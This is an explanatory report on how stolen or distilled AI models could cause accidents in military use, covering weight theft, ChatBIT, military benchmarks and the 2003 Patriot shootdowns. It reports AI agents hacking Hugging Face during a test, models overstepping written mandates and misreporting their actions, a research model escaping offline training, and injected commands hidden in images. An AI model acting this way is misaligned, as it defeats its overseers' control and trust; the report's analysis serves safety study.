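# Accidents from Stolen AI Models in Military and Critical Systems

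## What a stolen model is, and what testing it would skip

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies build these models at great expense. Before releasing a new model to the public, a company tests what it can do and how it behaves, and sometimes decides to hold it back. A state that stole a frontier model could use it in a weapon, a command post, a power grid or a hacking operation without these checks. If the model then caused harm that the state's operators did not intend, that would be an accident with a stolen model.

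No accident caused by a stolen AI model has become public. The evidence on how one might happen comes from related cases, including military systems built on foreign models that anyone can download, missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft, and AI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test. Each case has something in common with a stolen model but also differs from it in important ways.

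### Weights, and what a copy of them allows

A developer trains a language model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output comes close to what the developer wants. Someone who copies the weights can run the model, given computers and the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. A thief therefore avoids the expense of training, which a 2024 study by the research organization RAND on protecting weights put at a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in 2024. RAND considered the architecture harder to guard than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, and thought a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

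The defender's main advantage is the size of a frontier model's weights, which fill terabytes of storage. A transfer that large is easier to notice than the leak of a design document.

A stolen model, in the strict sense, is one that someone runs from weights copied without the developer's consent. In this report, the thief is the state that takes and uses the weights, and the victim is the developer that lost them, together with its government. The thief gets the model as training left it, with its skills, its habit of refusing some requests, and its faults, but without the safeguards on the developer's servers. Those safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, staff and software that watch for trouble, and the power to cut off a user. RAND judged that a thief could readily abuse a model "without restrictions or monitoring". The lack of safeguards also matters for accidents,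 because a company that discovers a fault in its model can correct it or switch the model off, but cannot do either to a copy on a foreign army's computers.

### Three routes into a foreign military

Stealing weights is only one way a state can obtain another country's AI, and so far it is the least documented.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to prompts, is much better documented. It copies a model's behavior but not its weights. Developers routinely do it legitimately, often to make a smaller version of their own model. The dispute concerns companies that do it to a competitor's model through false accounts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collects the known campaigns. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model to three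 Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One outside estimate puts that at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 6.4 billion in the data set that taught DeepSeek's R1 model by example. One network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. CNAS concedes that outsiders cannot measure how much the Chinese models gained, because they would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and they have neither the model nor the data.

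Kelley's (2026) *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. The word "steal" in the headline can mislead, because a company that distills a model never holds a copy of it. Later that month OpenAI linked a distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*, the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to decrypt it and write it out in another. OpenAI worried that such copying could reproduce advanced capabilities without the safeguards. A distilled model is a new model, so its safety depends on its new maker.

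The remaining route is to download weights that a developer has made public. RAND left such models out of its study because guarding one copy would not stop anyone from downloading another.

The military cases documented so far all involve the last two routes, and none of the systems runs on stolen weights. Chinese military researchers have adapted Llama, whose weights the American company Meta released. CNAS reports that China's security apparatus has also adopted models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude, so a single system may involve both routes.

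### The record of known weight theft

At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their models' weights, and for a description of their defenses. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of Alper's Reuters report on the letters, contrasts the many reported cases of distillation with the few known thefts of weights by hostile actors. RAND had counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak was a theft by a state for military use.

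The closest newer case came in the following weeks, when Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed two intrusions in October 2026. The earlier one exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), lists the unfinished weights of a few customers' models among the exposed data. The models did not belong to a frontier laboratory. Fireworks' investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), and the company described the attacks as part of a wave in which criminals hijack and resell access to AI services.

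At the frontier laboratories themselves the known breaches concern other things. The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation in November 2026 that lists several:

- In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages on the company's AI technology on behalf of China.
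- In July security researchers used an Anthropic model to reach OpenAI's main code repository, which OpenAI says does not contain its weights.
- In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

None of these is a reported theft of weights, but they show that people with very different means have got inside. The public record is not enough to establish how often states have tried to steal weights, or succeeded. Copying a file leaves the original in place, a thief who plans to use the model has good reason to keep quiet, and a victim may not want to disclose the loss. Khanna put his question to the companies because only they could answer it.

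### Accident, misuse and induced failure

Harm from a stolen model could come about in different ways, and testing does not help equally against all of them.

An accident is harm that the people operating the system did not intend. For example, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its agents were at hacking. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a network connection. During the test, the agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, which OpenAI had not wanted them to do.

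Misuse is harm that the operators intend. Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek, according to CNAS. If such a system carries out psychological warfare as ordered, any resulting harm to people in Taiwan is misuse, and testing the model for reliability would only make it more effective.

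An induced failure is one that an outside party deliberately triggers in someone else's system. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for lawyers, describes attackers who corrupt a model's training data so that its answers become subtly wrong. If a state trained a stolen model further on intercepted radio messages, an adversary who knew this could broadcast many false ones. When the model started making mistakes, the state's officers might well think it was an accident, since, as the article explains, such changes are hard to tell from a model's ordinary drift.

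A single operation can involve both misuse and an accident. If a cyber team orders an agent to break into a ministry, and the agent does so but also takes down a hospital that shares a supplier with the ministry, the break-in is misuse and the hospital outage is an accident.

### What a developer does before release

Testing begins with the model's capability, meaning how much it can do if it tries, especially in dangerous fields. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity on the company's own scale. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this meant that with the right tools and access, the model could find new security holes and work out an attack on a well-defended system without a person guiding each step.

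Evaluations of behavior instead test what the model does when nobody has told it to do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in simulated hacking exercises. It watched for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install, on targets outside the exercise. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and none in a smaller set of runs for GPT-5.5. Some of these attacks came after the instructions had ruled out anything not on a list. In some runs the model reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, on the ground that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

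The institute cautioned that the model may have recognized the exercise as a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards were also off during these runs, so the figures are closer to what a thief would get than to what an ordinary customer would.

A developer can also limit who gets the model. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *واشنطن تخشى سرقة الصين نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركية*, Google at first restricted Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity experts, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organizations. The developer can keep monitoring the model, too. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions during a training run that should have stayed offline. According to Mint, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI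 then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better precautions.

The last resort is not to release the model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but on 28 September it emerged that the company had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes two kinds of failure. The model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI called the second failure deceptive behavior and found more of it than in GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

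Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a hard task is done, and Jain described the balance between persistence and staying within limits as difficult to find. An engineer who had stolen the weights would probably test the model by giving it hard tasks and counting how many it finished. By that measure, the shelved model might well look like an improvement. OpenAI found the faults because it went looking for them, and it could compare the results with those of an earlier model.

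A thief who copied GPT-6.1 Astra's weights in August would have held a model that its maker later judged unfit for release, and would have learned of that judgment only from the newspapers, if at all. Press accounts of the decision give no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how bad the model was. A developer's testing also doesn't make a model safe, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. A state can test a stolen model itself, and whether it would do any better with a model it built is a separate question.

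### Three posts for a stolen model

Suppose that a state copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model and, short of time, puts the model to work in three places.

At an intelligence desk, a stolen model reads intercepted messages, foreign news and reports on satellite images, and writes summaries for commanders. Analysts have hours, sometimes days, to check them. The most important thing here is that the model is truthful about what it has read and what it has guessed, and GPT-6.1 Astra got something close to this wrong.

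In an air-defense command post, the model receives radar tracks and identification signals and flags aircraft or missiles that look hostile. A person still gives the order to fire, with a minute or less to decide. The state may miss less testing than expected by stealing the model, because a developer of chatbots and coding tools has little reason to test a model on radar tracks. The danger at this post is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

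The offensive cyber team runs the model as an agent, with a command line and an internet connection. Its mandate, meaning what the team has told and authorized it to do, is to get into one foreign ministry's network and copy documents without damaging anything. Nobody writes down the limits that seem obvious, such as staying out of hospitals and the networks of friendly states. The British institute's tests are directly relevant to this use because they measured how often a model went beyond a written mandate. The team would also have reason to train away the model's refusals, since it needs a model that will break into computers. The developer's monitoring, the kind that caught OpenAI's stray research model within 15 minutes, would not cover the stolen copy running in another country.

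## Language models on military data: ChatBIT and later systems

ChatBIT, a Chinese system that answers questions about military affairs, was the first well-documented case of a military research body building on another country's language model. Its developers downloaded a model that Meta had published, so there was no theft. But like someone who had stolen a model's weights, they had to make a general-purpose model useful on military material and then find out how far officers could rely on it.

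### Building ChatBIT

Six researchers built the system. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, 张, 李 and colleagues (2024) started from the complaint that the language models researchers were then using hallucinated, or made things up, too often for their output to be used directly in military open-source intelligence. This kind of intelligence is drawn from public material such as news reports and official documents.

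The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune Llama 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialized set of examples. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization, Cheung (2024) links the project to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only some small extra matrices. A layer that multiplied its input by a large matrix W now multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W. A research institute can do this without the computers it would need to train a model from scratch.

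Beyond answering questions, the researchers intended to explore using ChatBIT for strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making, according to Pomfret and Pang's late 2024 Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Meta's terms prohibit military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized. It had little means of enforcing the ban, since anyone can download the weights. Meta also called the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of its model irrelevant.

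### What the ChatBIT scores measure

张 and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, which is also based on Llama 13B, on questions about military knowledge. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on all four metrics. They concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information.

The metrics cannot support that conclusion on their own, because they measure only overlap in wording. BLEU counts how many of the short word sequences in a model's answer also appear in a reference answer written beforehand. The three versions of ROUGE measure how much of the reference answer also appears in the model's, counted in single words, word pairs, or the longest sequence of words that both share in the same order. If the reference answer is "the destroyer left port on 3 May", then "the destroyer left port on 8 May" scores well despite the wrong date, while a correct answer in different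 words scores badly.

The team also published sample answers. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. The samples are more informative than the scores, but the researchers chose which ones to publish.

A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* credited ChatBIT with about 90 percent of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Cheung, that figure originally referred to Vicuna, a model that ChatBIT beat by a few points.

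Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or computing power, and the researchers did not disclose whether it had been put into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the project had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, but the public evidence gives little reason to disagree with her. Cheung thought ChatBIT looked powerful, though he relied on the same scores and samples. The case does show that researchers at the PLA's own academy judged a military model mainly by the wording of its answers and considered the result promising enough to propose it for command decisions.

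### From Llama to distilled models

Other Chinese defense researchers were adapting Llama at about the same time. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second, faster program adjusted the jamming moment by moment. Cheung reports that this raised their measure of success by roughly 25 to 31 percent in simulation.

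By 2025 the emphasis had moved toward buying AI systems and feeding them secret data. *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 study by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, judged that the PLA and China's defense industry had likely procured generative AI for open-source intelligence. It also describes a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defense institute proposed to train a military language model on five kinds of intelligence: public material, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, imagery and maps, and technical data. ChatBIT had used only what its makers could find online. Chinese models were also replacing Llama as the starting point. The obvious example is DeepSeek's models, which China's security apparatus has adopted. This report considers later whether domestic models would serve a thief equally well.

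Recorded Future found that PLA-linked authors have also weighed better collection and analysis against various risks of using generative AI for intelligence work. *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control*, a Chinese study, concluded that such tools could greatly improve intelligence, but that their limitations could have catastrophic consequences.

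The widest survey so far is a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, published at the end of July 2026 as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). The full text, which NDTV carried, describes a PLA unit in Beijing, Unit 96941, that wanted help with sensitive military source code. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used those summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks.

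Much of the Reuters review relies on Jamestown Foundation research, but the two accounts of this unit differ. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, because the Rocket Force holds all the unit numbers that begin with 96. He also reports that the researchers found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Summarizing code is a narrow task, the kind a small model can learn well from a large one.

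Several other cases have little to do with American language models. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyze video after losing contact with its operators. The Academy of Military Science ran a small target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated naval operations. Reuters does not name an American teacher model in either case.

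Cheung regards the published papers as a minimum estimate of Chinese capabilities, because one to two years usually pass between an experiment and its publication in China. The papers from 2024 to 2026 would then describe work on models from 2023 and 2024. This argument is sound for technique but weaker for deployment, since a published experiment may not lead to a system that soldiers use, and researchers tend to publish what worked.

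### How military data differ from training data

Both the 2024 team's complaint about hallucination and later researchers' wish to train on secret intelligence come from distribution shift, the mismatch between training data and the data a model meets in use. Suppose P(x, y) is the probability of meeting an input x whose correct answer is y. Training adjusts the weights to make the average error low under one distribution, P_train. If the data in use follow another distribution, P_use, a low average error under P_train does not guarantee a low error under P_use. The model may still do well, but someone has to test it to find out.

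Commercial developers train language models mostly on public text, including web pages, books and computer code, and then on example conversations that show how to respond helpfully. This material includes a lot of writing about war, such as army manuals, government press releases, and long accounts by historians and enthusiasts. However, most of that writing is for readers who need things explained, and authors writing after a battle usually know how it ended.

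An intercepted message may consist of a call sign, a time, a grid reference and some abbreviations that only one brigade uses. The formats are classified, so commercial developers have never seen them. Familiar words can also mean something else. "Exercise" in a newspaper normally means a training exercise, but in an intercepted order it may be cover for a real troop movement.

Sensor data are even less like the web text that language models learn from. A radar track is a series of positions, speeds and signal strengths, with gaps where the radar lost its target. A language model can accept these numbers as text, but few web pages pair a radar track with what the object turned out to be.

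Military data also contain deliberate lies. Unlike lies on the internet, an enemy's deception is aimed at one particular reader, and the enemy improves it when it fails. Dummy tanks and false radio traffic, for example, are meant to make the wrong answer look likely. Models give an enemy a new way to deceive. Cheung describes an experiment in which researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands inside pictures of tanks and warships. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly read the hidden commands and followed them. This would be an induced failure, and testing a model on unaltered photographs would not reveal it.

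Finally, the events that matter most are rare, and rarity alone can make a model that tests well unreliable in use. Suppose a model flags reports that indicate preparations for an attack. It catches 95 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. In a test on 100 real and 100 harmless cases, 95 of its 100 flags are correct. But if only one report in 1,000 concerns a real attack when officers use the model, the same model raises about 50 false alarms per 1,000 reports and, nearly always, the one true alarm. Only about 2 percent of its flags are then correct, and officers who see so many false alarms will probably stop reading them.

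### Why fine-tuning teaches fluency before judgment

Fine-tuning on military examples is the usual way to address distribution shift, and how much it helps depends on what the examples contain and how many there are. Meta trained Llama 13B on about a trillion tokens. If each of ChatBIT's 100,000 records was 500 tokens long, which is a guess, fine-tuning added 50 million tokens, or one for every 20,000 in Llama's original training.

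Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next word of each example. Military terms and the standard layout of an answer appear in almost every record, so the model sees them tens of thousands of times. An unusual case, such as a source who had been reliable for years and then began to lie, might appear once or never. Even when it appears, the example gives only the right answer, and the model may learn that answer without the reason for it. The model therefore soon sounds like an officer but has had far less practice at doubting a report as an experienced officer would.

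A recent benchmark measures some of this. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project by two South Korean universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems, adapted a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to military work on a much larger scale than ChatBIT. The team gathered 8,119 public documents from the US armed forces and government and filtered them to about 107 million tokens for further training. They added 255,000 question-and-answer pairs from doctrine and ten years of defense news, then trained the model to prefer good answers to flawed ones.

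They tested the adapted model with 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open ones on documents kept out of its training. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 72.0 percent for the original model to 86.0 percent. Another language model graded the open answers out of 100. The grade for completeness rose by about 12 points, from 47.7 to 59.9, but the grade for correctness rose by less than 6, from 55.4 to 60.9. A language model is an imperfect judge of correctness, so the exact gap may not mean much, but fine-tuning would be expected to improve completeness more than correctness.

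The training also temporarily lowered the model's scores on general tests, a loss that a hurried team could miss. The original model averaged 64.0 on tests in areas such as mathematics and science. Its average fell to 63.0 after training on military documents and to 61.7 after training on question-and-answer pairs, even though the researchers had mixed ordinary text and examples into both stages to prevent this. The final stage, again with mostly general examples, raised the average to 64.7.

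GPT-5, which the team had not trained on military data, scored 92.2 percent on the multiple-choice questions, higher than the adapted model. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5, because Park and colleagues had used it to filter the questions. The test also covers public, English-language and mostly American documents, the military material a commercial model is most likely to have seen. The researchers acknowledge that the test covers classified procedures less well, and they do not intend the adapted model for real operations.

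### Tests that go beyond documents

Knowing doctrine is only a small part of intelligence work. Anthropic's evaluation *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) provides the strongest evidence that general-purpose models can do some of the rest.

Anthropic tested whether models could work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person, using 200 tasks built from invented posts from two fictional protest movements. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model on this test, finished in about 11 minutes. Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that anyone can download, did about as well on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind when people better concealed the links between their accounts. Anthropic concedes that the invented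 posts are not fully realistic.

In another test, models had to find where a photograph was taken without any search tool. Mythos Preview, which was not trained specifically for this, had a median error of 37 kilometers over 6,000 photographs. Anthropic compared this with 151 kilometers for the top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street images. The comparison is rough because the players had different pictures and could look around the scene. Fewer than a quarter of the model's guesses were within one kilometer. That accuracy would be good enough to tell an analyst where to look, but not for much else.

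Anthropic also had models write the flight software for simulated attack drones. Each drone started a few hundred meters from a vehicle, and the software had to follow the vehicle by camera and steer the drone into it. A model had up to 12 launches and could improve its code after seeing the result of each one. Opus 5 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models.

| Simulated target | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
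|---|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle in bright colors | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Vehicle in a drab color | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Camouflaged, evading or among decoys | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

The same thing happened in navigation. With accurate GPS signals, most of the models brought the drone to within a meter or two of its destination. When GPS dropped out, Opus 5 detected that the sensors disagreed and still got about a third of its flights to within five meters, while Kimi K3 kept relying on the signal and ended well over a hundred meters away. Every model did badly when a false signal drifted slowly.

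In these tests the models did best where nobody was trying to fool them. This fits the view that deception is a form of distribution shift but doesn't prove it. Camouflage makes the task harder for people too, and Anthropic had no human engineers attempt it. The company thinks its simulation may exaggerate the effect of camouflage in some respects. It also regards the results as a lower estimate of what the models can do, because they worked alone and a human partner could correct many of their mistakes. A company that sells a model has reasons both to advertise its abilities and to warn of their misuse, but Anthropic also published the failures.

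*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tests another ability, choosing what to attack, in a simulated military crisis. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, targets with both military and civilian uses, such as power plants, and purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. The law of war forbids attacking civilian targets under the principle of distinction.

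Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 for each of three models. Llama 3.1, a later model in the family ChatBIT was built on, struck a civilian target in about two thirds of its runs, compared with about one third for GPT-4o and one sixth for Google's Gemini 2.5. The average number of civilian strikes per run was 3.47 for Llama, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini, and only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. A run allowed up to 252 actions, so Llama averaged about one civilian strike per 70 possible actions. Whether that rate is low depends on the use, since an army that bombed a hospital once in every 70 decisions would regularly commit war crimes.

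These figures probably do not predict what a military system would do. Drinkall notes that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged the models to choose them, and he had no human players for comparison. The simulation left out random events and uncertain information. All three models are also well behind the best of 2026. The study does support the narrower finding that the choice of model changed the legal risk more than the region in which the crisis took place did. The expected harm to civilians per strike also grew over the course of a run.

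*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 commercial and open models on 519 questions drawn from US doctrine and the law of war, and found wide variation and systematic failures. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on 136 tactical scenarios built from real wars since 1945. The open-source models' reasoning got much worse when the terrain was complicated or one side was far stronger than the other. Both benchmarks are hard to compare with the other tests because each team wrote its own questions and decided what counted as a good answer.

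### Are commercial models unfit for military use?

Khlaaf and Myers West, researchers at the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models. They write that the neural networks behind these models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution". On this view, a narrow model built for one military task will do that task better. They add that commercial models give an enemy more ways to attack, since attackers can corrupt or probe a widely used model.

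The first part has not held up well as a statement about capability. Anthropic's models located photographs better than expert players without being trained to do so, and GPT-5 outscored a model that Park and colleagues had built for military questions. The rule is also hard to test. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what a commercial model's training data contain, so any success can be attributed to them, including these two, which involved geography and public doctrine. It is more useful to ask which military tasks resemble public data closely enough for a commercial model to do them well. Reading long documents, translating, finding places and writing code seem to, but recognizing a decoy or a falsified signal does not yet.

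Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a better argument about reliability in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start from the way engineers judge nuclear plants and weapons. Engineers first set an acceptable level of risk, then have to show that the system stays below it. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, recommended that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year per 10,000 people, with a far lower design target. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI systems fail in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures. A commander can therefore learn little about the model's worst guesses from comparing it with GeoGuessr players.

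The benchmarks are far too small to show that a model meets a standard of this kind. Suppose an army wants to be 95 percent sure that a model makes a dangerous error in fewer than one of 10,000 uses. Even if it sees no such errors in testing, it needs about 30,000 trials, because the required number is roughly three divided by the highest error rate it will accept. The largest test described above had a few thousand questions, and the models got many of them wrong. The trials would also have to resemble actual use, including an enemy trying to deceive the model.

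The critics and Anthropic are thus mostly measuring different things. Anthropic asked whether a model can help someone who accepts frequent failure, such as a small armed group that would otherwise have no drone software. Khlaaf and Myers West ask whether a state should trust the same model with decisions that can kill the wrong people. A model can be useful for the first purpose but unfit for the second, and a military that sees only the impressive results could easily confuse the two. Khlaaf and Myers West's standard would also rule out many uses in which a person checks everything and an error only wastes time, so it makes most sense for systems that act quickly or that nobody can check.

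### The stolen model at the intelligence desk

A state that stole a frontier model today would start far ahead of ChatBIT's makers. The stolen model could read long files in minutes, and if it resembled GPT-5, it would know public doctrine better than a small model with special training. It would still make things up, as PLA researchers complained that the models available to them did, but less often. The evidence suggests that it would be a real help with the part of the desk's work that uses foreign news and official documents, where an analyst could check an answer against the original.

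Suppose that the state fine-tunes the model on 100,000 of its own past intelligence reports and uses it to summarize intercepted messages. The model would quickly learn the service's abbreviations and report layout. It would also learn to write "probably" where reports usually do, which need not be where the evidence is thin. Before the fine-tuning, a clumsy phrase or a misread abbreviation would have warned the analyst that the model was struggling with the material. Fine-tuning would remove those warnings but might well leave the mistakes. If the enemy then sent false radio traffic about a troop movement, the model would summarize it in the service's own style, ready to be passed on. The false AI report about a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 shows that such a report can travel a long way before anyone checks it.

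The state could guard against this by testing the model on old cases whose outcome it now knows, including some in which an enemy had deceived it, and grading whether the model's summaries were true. The cases would have to come from outside the fine-tuning set, or the model could repeat what it had learned. A state that stole the model would be better placed to do this than the developer, which could not run the test without access to the classified archive. The same is true of a state that downloads a model legally, so this danger comes from the military data and the haste rather than from the theft.

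Theft does remove outside criticism. The ChatBIT team published its methods, and within months outsiders had pointed out how little training data it used and which model the widely quoted 90 percent figure belonged to. Engineers working on a stolen model could not publish anything, and they could not ask whether the developer had seen the model invent sources or hide its uncertainty. They would have to find that out in use, when a night's intercepts can contain more messages than the analysts have time to reread.

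## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: accidents in fast, complex systems

An analyst who doubts a summary can usually go back to the original message, but an air-defense crew may have only a minute to decide whether to fire. The Patriot, an American radar-guided missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has been able to automate much of that decision since the Army fielded it in 1984. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The system contained no language model and was not stolen, but investigators worked out in some detail how a fast, automated weapon fired on its own side while people were in charge of it.

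### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

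The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The Patriot computer had assigned the symbol by comparing the object's flight path and other characteristics with a set of criteria. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

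Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented the mistake. A ground unit sends a radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The pilot and navigator therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. The battery could send an encrypted signal, called Mode 4, but it lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might also have prevented the Tornado from replying in Mode 1.

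The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighboring battery, and could not see the wider airspace picture. The board thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The lack of a direct link to headquarters may also explain why the battery had trouble getting its Mode 1 codes.

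The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and it found no negligence.

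### The F/A-18

Within two days of the Tornado shootdown, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar. Nobody was hurt. As a precaution after the shootdown, commanders had left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. UPI (2003) reported that he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last email home. Two Patriot batteries reported to a command center that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile, according to the summary of Central Command's investigation quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The officer directing the battle then ordered the launchers brought to ready status.

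Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the officer meant that order only as preparation to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a launcher fires as soon as it is ready and has a target. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's effort to improve its operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

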